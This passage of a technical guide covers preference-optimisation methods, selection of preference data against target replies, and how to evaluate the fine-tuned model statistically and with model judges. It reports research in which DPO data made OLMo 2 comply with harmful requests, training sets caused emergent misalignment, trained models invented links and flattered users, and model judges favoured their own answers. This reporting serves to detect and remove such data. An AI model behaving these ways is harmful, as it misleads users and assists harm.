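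A model can become better than its targets. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can in principle surpass its demonstrator, and in the earlier experiment with bold headings, DPO pushed a model past its chosen responses. But going past the targets helps only if the difference between chosen and rejected responses points towards better replies. A team with weak targets has little reason to expect that, so it should spend its day rewriting them.

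### Adding real judgments

The 72 blind comparisons would give the team some labels that don't rest on an assumption. Several methods can use a small number of such labels.

For KTO, which needs good and bad replies but no pairs, the team could use old replies that led customers to complain as the bad ones. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe it, KTO pushes the reward $\hat r(y)$ of a good reply above a moving baseline and that of a bad reply below it. Leaving out optional weights, the losses are

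$$\text{good: } -\sigma\big(\hat r(y) - z\big) \qquad \text{bad: } -\sigma\big(z - \hat r(y)\big) \qquad z = \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The baseline $z$ is the average reward of the model's current replies. A good reply must therefore gain more probability than a typical one, which is stricter than requiring it to beat a rejected reply whose probability is falling. Because $z$ is never negative, the good reply is also pushed above its original probability. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that this is a disadvantage when the "good" replies are worse than what the model already writes. Telltale differences between good and bad replies also remain a danger, for instance if all the complaints concern replies from an old template.

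Semi-supervised methods combine a few real pairs with many unlabelled responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim et al., 2025) proposes one called SSPO. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen response in each real pair above the rejected one. It then finds the threshold that best separates the chosen scores from the rejected ones, and labels unlabelled responses above it as good and those below it as bad. Training starts with the real pairs alone and gradually shifts weight to the guessed labels.

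The main experiments used 611 real pairs, which is 1% of UltraFeedback, and 20,786 unpaired responses from a chat dataset. By the end of training, the real pairs could have as little as 3% of the weight. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SPA is a competing method in which the model labels its own new pairs.

| Method | Mistral 7B, 611 pairs | Mistral 7B, 6,113 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 611 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 6,113 pairs |
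|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

With Mistral, SSPO did better on 611 pairs than any other method did on ten times as many. With Llama 3 and 611 pairs, it had no such advantage, and another semi-supervised method scored 14.9%. DPO also didn't use the 20,786 extra responses, so some of SSPO's lead may come from the additional good text rather than its labels.

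Six hundred pairs is still more than the support team has. In a toy experiment closer to the team's situation, the researchers trained a small model to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest, using ten pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples. SSPO reached 84% accuracy and DPO 74%. Ten pairs were enough because the rule was simple. A threshold learned from ten pairs of support replies could easily separate polite replies from curt ones rather than good ones from bad, and every guessed label would then repeat that mistake.

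*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer judgments from each person, but only after a great deal of preparation. It generated more than a million preferences for invented users and trained Llama 3.2 3B to predict what a user would prefer from a few of that user's earlier choices. A new user labels four or eight pairs, which go into the prompt, and the model needs no further training. In a study with 50 real people, participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time and to an SFT model's 72% of the time.

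These figures are close to the 68.8% in DITTO's user study, but the two studies used different tasks and baselines. The methods also obtain very different amounts of information from each person. Eight choices between two responses can distinguish at most $2^8 = 256$ kinds of user, whereas a single email contains far more evidence of its writer's style. FSPO compensates by using what it has already learned about how users tend to differ. In its test on film and book reviews, going from four labelled pairs to eight raised the win rate only from 78.4% to 80.4%.

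FSPO could probably infer from a few of the support team's choices that the team prefers short, plain replies, because many of the invented users differed in such preferences. It would be less likely to infer the team's 30-day limit on parcel claims, because none of the invented users ran a parcel company with that rule.

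## Using the target set to choose among existing preference pairs

The team can choose from preference pairs that other people have already judged instead of building its own. Suppose it finds a public dataset of 300,000 pairs, few of them about customer support, and wants to train on the 5,000 that would bring the model closest to its 24 target replies. Gradient methods such as LESS seem to apply to preference pairs, since a pair has a gradient just as a single example does, although a pair's gradient describes the difference between two responses and an unpaired target's gradient describes only one.

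### Comparing one reply with a difference between two

Write $g_t$ for the gradient of a target reply's log-probability, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ for those of a pair's chosen and rejected responses. An SFT step on the target moves the parameters along $g_t$, and a DPO step on the pair moves them along $g_w - g_l$. The similarity between the two is

$$\langle g_t,\; g_w - g_l\rangle = \langle g_t, g_w\rangle - \langle g_t, g_l\rangle$$

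A pair scores well if its chosen response is more like the targets than its rejected response is, in any respect. If the targets are all short, a pair of pasta recipes can score well just because the chosen recipe is shorter.

An example with two dimensions makes the problem concrete. The first number stands for content, such as applying the 30-day limit correctly, and the second for style, such as length and tone. Style affects every sentence, so let the target's gradient be (1, 2). A "content pair" has two replies in the same style, and only the chosen one makes the right decision, so its difference is (1, 0). A "style pair" has two replies that make the same decision, and only the chosen one has the target's style, so its difference is (0, 1). Their cosines with the target are

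$$\text{content pair: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45 \qquad \text{style pair: } \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.89$$

The style pair scores higher, although the team cares more about the decision. Suppose the team also has a rejected reply to the same message, in the same style but with the wrong decision, and its gradient is (0, 2). Subtracting that gradient from the target leaves (1, 0), so the content pair then scores 1 and the style pair scores 0.

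The correction works only if the rejected reply's style is close to the target's.

| Rejected reply | Direction after subtraction | Content pair | Style pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| (0, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (1, −1) | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Selection favours the content pair only when the rejected reply has more than half of the target's style. A reply sampled from the model may well have less than that. If the rejected reply has more of the style than the target does, as in the last row, selection favours pairs that discourage the style. The previous section's damaged copies, in which an agent changes only the decision, are closest to the (0, 2) row.

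A rejected reply can also be too similar to the original. If the damage is so slight that the copy's gradient is (0.9, 2), subtracting it leaves only (0.1, 0). An estimation error of 0.2 in the style dimension would change this to (0.1, 0.2), which points in the same direction as the original target. The damage should therefore change something that matters, and the team should average over many of these differences.

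### Making pairs from the target set

*ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each target into a pair before using it for selection. It selects ordinary SFT data, but the same target pairs could be used to choose among preference pairs.

The method begins with a warm-up on a random 5% of the pool, as LESS does, and adds a short round of DPO. It then needs a better and a worse response to each target prompt. If the prompt has a reference answer, that answer is the better response, and the worse one is usually a wrong answer from the model. Otherwise, two models trained on different data each write a response, and GPT-4 scores them.

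ProDS measures each candidate against two groups of these pairs. In one group, the DPO gradient points from the worse response to the better one. In the other, the responses are the wrong way round, so the gradient points towards the worse one. Writing $\Gamma_{\text{good}}$ and $\Gamma_{\text{bad}}$ for a candidate's weighted similarity to each group, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \Lambda_x\,\Gamma_{\text{good}}(x) - (1-\Lambda_x)\,\Gamma_{\text{bad}}(x)$$

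A randomised search sets $\Lambda_x$ separately for each candidate so as to maximise the total score.

With 5% of the 270,000-example pool used in the LESS experiments, ProDS beat the best LESS result by 0.6 points on MMLU, 0.4 on TyDiQA and 1.2 on BBH. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gain on BBH to its answers, which include reasoning and so leave more room for responses to differ in quality. The gains are small, and the BBH test had only 920 questions.

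They also tested whether scoring in two directions helps. They compared each model with one trained on the full dataset, using a winning score of 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. Scoring in two directions gave 1.06, while scoring in one direction, with the better response first in every pair, gave 0.83. They concluded that the second direction adds information about what to avoid.

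The algebra suggests another explanation. Swapping the responses in a pair reverses the direction of its DPO gradient. Subtracting a candidate's similarity to a reversed pair is therefore the same as adding its similarity to the correct pair, apart from how much weight the pair receives. Most of the new effect must then come from $\Lambda_x$. Without it, the two-direction version scored 0.94. With 218 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.94 and 1.06 could be chance. If the search ran to completion, it would also give all the weight to whichever term helps the candidate more. A candidate close to the bad responses would then receive no penalty if it was also close to the good ones.

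ProDS might have learned only to select for length, since GPT-4 preferred responses that were 7% shorter on these prompts and ProDS selected shorter responses than a competing method. To check, Guo and colleagues built another training set of the same size from the longest responses available, keeping the same mix of 18 topics and skills. The model trained on this set scored 1.028, compared with 1.056 for the model trained on the ProDS selection. They took the small difference as evidence that ProDS had captured other preferences too.

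The result shows that short responses were not essential for a good score. But the long set kept only the ProDS selection's mix of topics and did almost as well, so the mix may explain most of the performance. A stronger test would compare the ProDS selection with random examples matched for both topic and length.

### Pairs on both sides

Once the team has made pairs from its targets, it can compare differences with differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write out the influence of a candidate pair on $m$ target pairs:

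$$\text{influence} = \beta^2\,w\,\Big\langle \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\big(g_w^{(i)} - g_l^{(i)}\big),\; g_w - g_l \Big\rangle$$

Here $w$ and $w_i$ are the DPO weights introduced earlier. Whatever the two responses in a pair share now cancels on both sides.

Even with this score, the highest-ranked pairs may not be the best training data. Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, along with 3,000 held-out pairs to guide selection and 300 for testing. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. After each pass of DPO, they divided the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on one third at a time.

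Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and made the models favour the rejected responses on average. With the highest third, the test loss fell and then rose, even though the average margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing. This can happen if a few margins become very large while others shrink. For example, two pairs with margins of 0.5 have an average loss of 0.47. If the margins become 6 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.5, but the average loss rises to 0.66. Only training on the middle third steadily improved both the test loss and the average margin.

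The researchers therefore propose a truncated influence function, which discards pairs at both ends of the ranking. They argue that preference labels are partly subjective, so the average gradient of the held-out pairs is an imperfect guide, and a model trained on the pairs that match it most closely can overfit to its quirks. With 24 targets instead of 3,000 pairs, the support team would have a noisier guide, and so more reason to distrust the top of the ranking. The team could train one model on the top 5,000 pairs and another on the next 5,000, then compare them on held-out messages.

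Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for Llama-3.2-1B on one H100 GPU. Zhang and colleagues replace influence with two scores that are faster to compute. One is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the held-out pairs, much as in Train on Validation. The other is the model's current margin on the pair. The necessary passes over the data took five minutes, not counting the time to train the copy. Training on the pairs selected by both scores, which made up 50% to 64% of the data, improved win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it. Pairs that helped one model could harm another, so the team should score the pool with the model it intends to train.

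### Comparing internal activations

Pairs can also be compared using a model's internal activations, without computing gradients. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies this approach to a safety problem in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests that it had refused after SFT. Nobody had deliberately added the data that caused this, so the researchers had to search for it among 378,000 preference pairs.

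They collected 150 prompts on which the models before and after DPO behaved differently. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the earlier model, averaged its activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these 150 differences, $v$, is a direction that represents the lapse. Each training pair has a difference of its own, and its score is

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(v,\; a(x, y_w) - a(x, y_l)\big)$$

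where $a(x,y)$ is the average activation over response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with a request that the rejected one refused.

The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
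| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Swapping probably worked better than removal because a swapped pair trains the model to refuse, whereas a removed pair has no effect. Swapping's advantage also suggests that many of the labels were wrong. Swapping slightly lowered performance on school mathematics, and both methods made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

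Goodfire compared the activation method with a version of LESS adapted to DPO, which used 150 pairs of harmful and harmless responses as its targets, and with a language model that judged how harmful each response was. Both alternatives did better than the activation method at the smallest number of removed pairs tested, but the activation method did best when the researchers removed 30,000. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

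These results look much better than those of the OLMo 3 experiments on SFT data, in which removing high-scoring examples rarely changed a behaviour. The lapse in OLMo 2 appeared only during DPO, so it probably came from the DPO data. Many of the behaviours in the OLMo 3 study may have existed before the training that the researchers altered.

The support team could use the same score to find pairs to add. It would run each target reply and its damaged copies through the model, average the differences to get a direction, and rank the 300,000 pairs against that direction. If it used the model's own replies instead of damaged copies, the direction would again include everything that distinguishes the team's writing from the model's.

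### Replacing target examples with a concept

Gradient methods can also use a direction in activation space as their target. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that influence scores based on a particular response tend to find training examples that share its words. In one test, the researchers wanted to find the data behind the malice in a model's answer about revenge, which also mentioned privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to clusters of training text about topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

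They choose a direction $v$ that represents a concept, for instance one that a simple classifier uses to recognise malicious responses. They then ask how training on an example $z$ would change the model's activation along that direction. Leaving out the sign convention, the influence is

$$\nabla_\theta \langle v, a(x_{\text{test}})\rangle^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for its curvature. The method still uses the test prompt, but its objective is no longer to reproduce the exact words of an answer.

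Two approximations, "projection difference" and "vector filter", are much faster. Both ignore the curvature and the way each input's activations depend on the parameters, and measure only the alignment between $v$ and the change in activations that training on $z$ encourages. Projection difference estimates that change by subtracting the activations on the model's own response, $y'$, from those on the training response. Vector filter uses only the activations on the training response. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to compute $H^{-1}$.

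| Method | Target | Score for a training example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Test response | Full gradients | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Concept | Full gradients | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Concept | $\langle v,\, a(x,y) - a(x,y')\rangle$ | 142 |
| Vector filter | Concept | $\langle v,\, a(x,y)\rangle$ | 57 |

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, each mixed half and half with harmless examples. On all four datasets, Concept Influence identified the harmful data better than ordinary influence functions did. The approximations also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but became unreliable when it did not. On mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model malicious.

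Vector filter, the method that takes the least compute, did best on a real dataset of assistant conversations. Training on the whole dataset raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it also raised its score for malicious answers from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction score, with a malice score of 0.8.

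All of these experiments used SFT data. For preference pairs, replacing $y'$ with the rejected response $y_l$ turns projection difference into Goodfire's score, apart from the scaling in the cosine. This is also faster, because the model no longer has to write a response to each prompt. Vector filter is less suitable for pairs because it uses only one response, so it doesn't measure whether the rejected response expresses the concept just as strongly.

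The activation score is probably enough for pairs about customer service. If most of the pool concerns other subjects, the team could use activations to make a shortlist and gradients to rank it. Neither step corrects a badly chosen direction, such as one computed from replies that are all short.

### Predicting the combined effect

A single pair's score doesn't predict how training on the whole dataset will change the model. In the OLMo 2 data, some pairs rewarded refusal and others rewarded compliance, and the model became more compliant overall. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict such combined effects without training. They represented many values as directions in activation space, then measured how the differences between chosen and rejected responses in a DPO dataset aligned with each direction.

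Their predictions for OLMo 3 7B had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the changes they measured after DPO. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from a lower tendency to refuse. If many values rise or fall with refusal, a method that detects the change in refusal will order most of them correctly. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the method can predict many independent values.

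The support team could still use it as a warning. If its 5,000 selected pairs aligned strongly with a direction for granting requests, the team would have reason to look for missing refusals before spending money on training.

### Finding and cancelling unwanted concepts

The team can check only for the concepts it thinks of. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search for concepts automatically by grouping related sparse autoencoder features into concepts and testing which ones differ most between chosen and rejected responses. They applied this method to Dolci, a preference dataset with about 260,000 pairs according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to test the resulting predictions.

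The researchers look at the data in two ways. In the global view, they start from a concept in the responses, such as refusal, and find the parts of the dataset that reward or discourage it. Predictions from this view explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). In the local view, they start from a kind of prompt and find what the labels reward there. This can separate refusing dangerous requests, which developers usually want, from refusing ordinary requests for advice. Predictions from this view explained only 58% of the variation, partly because many of the prompt groups made up about 0.1% of the data. The researchers measured these changes on prompts from Dolci, so predictions for very different prompts might be less accurate.

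The global view showed pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. The local view showed a group of pairs that rewarded flattering answers to speculative physics questions. After training on another group of pairs, about sensitive topics, the model added more links to its answers, nearly all to pages that did not exist.

Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept.

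- **Data filtering** removes the examples, or just the tokens, in which the concept explains the preference.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then removes it afterwards. The model can attribute the behaviour to the instruction instead of making it a general habit.
- **Activation steering** pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training. The model then has less need to learn it, and the push ends when training does.
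- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward that the model learns.

Reward shaping is the easiest to follow through the DPO loss. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly a response shows the concept, and let the desired reward be the original one minus $\lambda s(y)$. One way to apply this is to add the concept's contribution to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \lambda\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

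Suppose $s$ is 1 for a short reply and 0 for a long one, and $\lambda = 2$. If only the chosen reply is short, the pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.12 instead of 0.5, because shortness already accounts for much of the preference. If only the rejected reply is short, the weight starts at 0.88. Pairs of equal length keep a weight of 0.5. The team could therefore keep a useful pair about refunds even if its chosen reply is shorter.

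Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on traits they had added to 5% of the training prompts. The methods generally reduced these traits substantially, though token filtering worked less well for broad traits such as formality, which isn't confined to a few words. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best on unwanted formatting in the real data, such as bold text and emoji. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Using sparse autoencoder features limited this side effect but also removed less of the targeted formatting.

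For safety, reward shaping was the most consistent method across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase in refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Steering the model towards refusal on the chosen responses seems to have led it to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected responses, where the data discouraged refusals, worked better.

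The methods struggled with behaviours tied to one kind of prompt. The researchers tried to remove four such behaviours, but only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Flattery about physics shares much of its representation with other flattery, so a correction aimed at one small group of pairs may be too narrow. The support team faces a similar difficulty if it wants the model to be brief when it grants a claim and detailed when it refuses one.

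### Good selectors can build poor pairs

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) tested whether a score that reliably picks the best reply from a group also produces good preference pairs. In the test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model proposed engine designs for given requirements. A design succeeded only if it was feasible and had the right mass, as judged by a simplified simulation. A learned critic scored each design separately for feasibility and mass.

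The researchers combined the two scores in several ways. A plain sum adds them, and a weighted sum first multiplies the feasibility score by a weight. A hard gate discards designs that fail a feasibility threshold and ranks the rest by mass. The researchers used each rule to rank the same pool of designs and build 4,000 preference pairs. They then trained the same starting model on each set of pairs with three random seeds.

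In the table, "selection" is the share of the possible gain that a rule captured when choosing among 16 designs. The gaps are the average differences in feasibility and mass error between chosen and rejected designs. "Per draw" is the chance that a single design from the trained model succeeds. "Best of 16" is the chance of success when the same fixed gate picks one of 16 designs from that model.

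| Rule that built the pairs | Selection | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Per draw | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.134 | 0.596 |
| Feasibility weight 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.258 | 0.571 |
| Feasibility weight 0.1 | – | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.312 | 0.770 |
| Hard gate | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.311 | 0.758 |

The model trained on the gate's pairs succeeded in 31.1% of single draws, more than twice the 13.4% for the plain sum's pairs. But the plain sum was also bad at choosing designs, so this difference alone doesn't separate a score's value for selection from its value for training. The weight of 0.005 allows that separation because the researchers had tuned it to choose designs well, and it captured nearly as much of the possible gain as the gate. Yet the model trained on its pairs succeeded in only 25.8% of single draws and 57.1% of best-of-16 choices,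 compared with 31.1% and 75.8% for the gate.

Choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first, but DPO also depends on what the rejected candidate lacks. With the weight of 0.005, chosen and rejected designs differed greatly in mass but little in feasibility, so the pairs contained little information about feasibility. With the plain sum, the pairs contained little information about mass. The weight of 0.1 produced clear differences in both and matched the gate, although the two rules shared only 15% of their pairs.

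But balanced differences don't guarantee good pairs. In a preregistered test on programs for processing heart signals, Cieślak and Łubiński used a similar rule to choose weights for three other model families. The resulting pairs didn't match the gate's performance in any of the three.

The support team can at least check for this fault before training by reading 100 of its 5,000 selected pairs and recording whether the chosen and rejected responses differ in the decision, the facts, the length or the tone. If 80 differ in length and only five in the decision, the team has mostly selected style pairs. It should then correct the target direction or add its own pairs that differ only in the decision.

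## Checking that the trained model learned what was intended

The loss on the 24 target replies will almost certainly fall during training, whatever the model learns. If the team trained on the replies, the model may have memorised them. If the team used them to choose other data, it picked data expected to lower this same loss, so a fall mostly confirms that the selection method works as designed. A loss that barely moves is more informative, because it means something probably went wrong in training, such as too low a learning rate.

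### Splitting the examples

A fair test needs examples that were not used for training or selection. To test their ZOIF method, which estimates influence from loss values alone, He and colleagues used about a tenth of their examples to guide selection and kept the rest for the final test.

| Benchmark | Examples that guide selection | Examples that only test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,531 | 14,042 |
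| BBH | 649 | 5,862 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 1,174 | 10,570 |

The lopsided split makes sense because finding a direction takes far fewer examples than measuring a success rate. But copying it would leave the support team with two or three replies to guide training. Holding back six replies for testing would remove a quarter of the target set from training and still give a poor test, since a model that gets all six right could plausibly have a true success rate of 61%.

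A test message doesn't need a written reply, because an agent can read the model's answer and mark whether the decision and the facts are right. The team can therefore keep all 24 replies as targets and test on 200 new customer messages. The test messages should all be newer than the targets, and no parcel should appear in both sets.

The team used 200 earlier messages to find gaps in its set, so they no longer provide an unbiased test. The team can still use them to choose between versions of the model, but the version with the highest score will tend to have scored above its true success rate. If five versions each have a true success rate of 75% and make independent mistakes, the highest score in a test of 50 messages will average about 82%. The team should judge the chosen version by its score on the new messages.

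### Comparisons that isolate the target set

If the trained model gets 79% of messages right, the cause could be the target replies, fine-tuning in general, or abilities the model already had. Four comparisons help separate these explanations.

| Compared with | If the trained model is no better | If it is better |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | Training added nothing useful | Training helped, for whatever reason |
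| The untrained model with the 24 replies in its prompt | The team can skip training | Training taught something that the prompt did not |
| A model trained on the same amount of random data | Any similar training would have done | The choice of examples mattered |
| A model trained on replies of the same length and style, without the wanted behaviour | The model learned mostly length and style | The content of the replies mattered |

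He and colleagues reported two of these baselines for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The last row of this table shows the best of four versions of their method.

| Training data | MMLU | BBH | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.09 | 30.54 | 48.45 | 42.03 |
| 10,000 random examples | 45.27 | 34.33 | 69.51 | 49.70 |
| 10,000 chosen by ZOIF | 44.09 | 34.67 | 77.17 | 51.97 |

The selected data raised the average by 9.9 points, but random data raised it by 7.7. Most of the difference came from SQuAD. The average doesn't show that all 14 ways of choosing data left the model worse on MMLU than before training, even though MMLU questions had helped guide ZOIF's selection.

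Adding examples to a prompt makes it longer, which can itself change a model's behaviour. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) therefore recommends a further control, a prompt padded to the same length with random text. If the prompted model does well, the team could also combine prompting with fine-tuning, as *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) does by training models on prompts that already contain examples.

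The style control takes the most work. Agents answer the same 24 messages at the same length and in the same tone, but instead of giving the decision, the cause and the date, they write that the company is looking into the matter. They shouldn't write wrong decisions, because a model trained on those would get worse, and the gap between it and the model trained on the target set would then overstate what the latter learned.

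*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used a similar design to study emergent misalignment. It paired all but one of its harmful training sets with a control that had the same prompts, subject and format but different responses. The behaviour of the 104 models trained on controls shifted by an average of −0.023, so fine-tuning on the same prompts usually did little by itself. But one model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275, while no other control model shifted by more than 0.090. The team should therefore train its own control instead of assuming that style has no effect.

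### The arithmetic of small tests

Suppose agents compare 20 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote which, and prefer the trained model's reply in 15. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true win rate:

$$\frac{w + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{w(n-w)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

Here $w$ is the number of wins, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

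| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 61% to 100% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

If the trained model wins 15 of 20 comparisons, that is fair evidence that agents prefer it, but the preference could be slight or overwhelming. With 200 comparisons, the range of plausible win rates would be about a third as wide.

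The more familiar interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, has no width for 20 wins in 20. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated results and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, for tests with fewer than 100 items.

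Sampling ten replies to each of 20 messages doesn't make a test of 200. If replies to the same message have a correlation of $\rho$ in whether they succeed, $k$ replies per message are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 200 replies are worth about 36. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compared both kinds of interval on its own repeated trials. Those that allowed for shared prompts and settings were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

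### Several training runs

These intervals cover only the random variation from which messages are in the test. Training adds more, because the random seed sets the starting values of a LoRA add-on and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had already spent weeks building new datasets in response to differences smaller than the spread between these runs.

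With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90% probability takes about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each. Their $\sigma$ was 4.4 points, so a difference of 6.3 points would need 11 runs per recipe, and 3.2 points would need 40.

Results vary much less in other fine-tuning. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation over five seeds was 4.3 points on one language task (variance 18.22) and 0.3 points on another (variance 0.07). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated a fine-tune five times with different samples of documents and found that the results varied little compared with the effects it was studying. The team has to measure the variation in its own fine-tuning.

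Training on 24 replies is quick, so the team can run each recipe five times. The average over runs shows whether the target set works, but the team will release only one model and should test that model separately. It should choose which run to release before the test, because picking the best one afterward inflates the score again.

### Using a model as the judge

Five runs of several recipes produce thousands of replies, so the team will probably want a language model to judge most of them. Recent measurements don't consistently support model judges' reputation for favouring long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found a correlation below 0.011 between verdicts and differences in length for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Some judges preferred the longer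 answer, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04).

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that all five of the 2026 judges they tested penalised a better answer for padding. However, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight medical answers. Nobody had padded those answers, so the longer ones may have contained more useful information.

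The team can test its judge by adding filler to 30 good replies and having the judge compare each padded reply with the original. It should also check whether the trained model still wins when its reply is about as long as the competing reply.

Judges may also favour their own writing. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all the answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names reduced it slightly, which suggests that the judges were responding to a familiar style.

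Some apparent self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty. A judge that can't answer a question may vote for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared such votes with the same judge's votes for equally poor answers from other models. Uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured with earlier methods, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

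Uncertainty might explain the small effects for the two Qwen models in the medical test, because their answers ranked last and random errors tend to move low-ranked answers towards the middle. It can't explain why Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did, since those answers ranked first overall.

The preference can extend to models trained on a judge's writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of student models, each on a different generator's responses, then had both generators judge the students' outputs. Their leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. It reached 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. If a language model helped draft the 24 target replies, it shouldn't judge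 the model trained on them.

The safest choice is a panel of judges from different families, none related to the trained model or to any model that helped write the targets. The team should also show each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues found that judges' preference for one position ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, where 0.5 would mean always choosing the same position. Two judges with a strong position bias were also highly repeatable, so a consistent verdict isn't necessarily fair. Scoring separate criteria may also help; *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average this way. In the medical test, removing the scoring criteria made little difference, but those judges ranked by overall impression in both versions.

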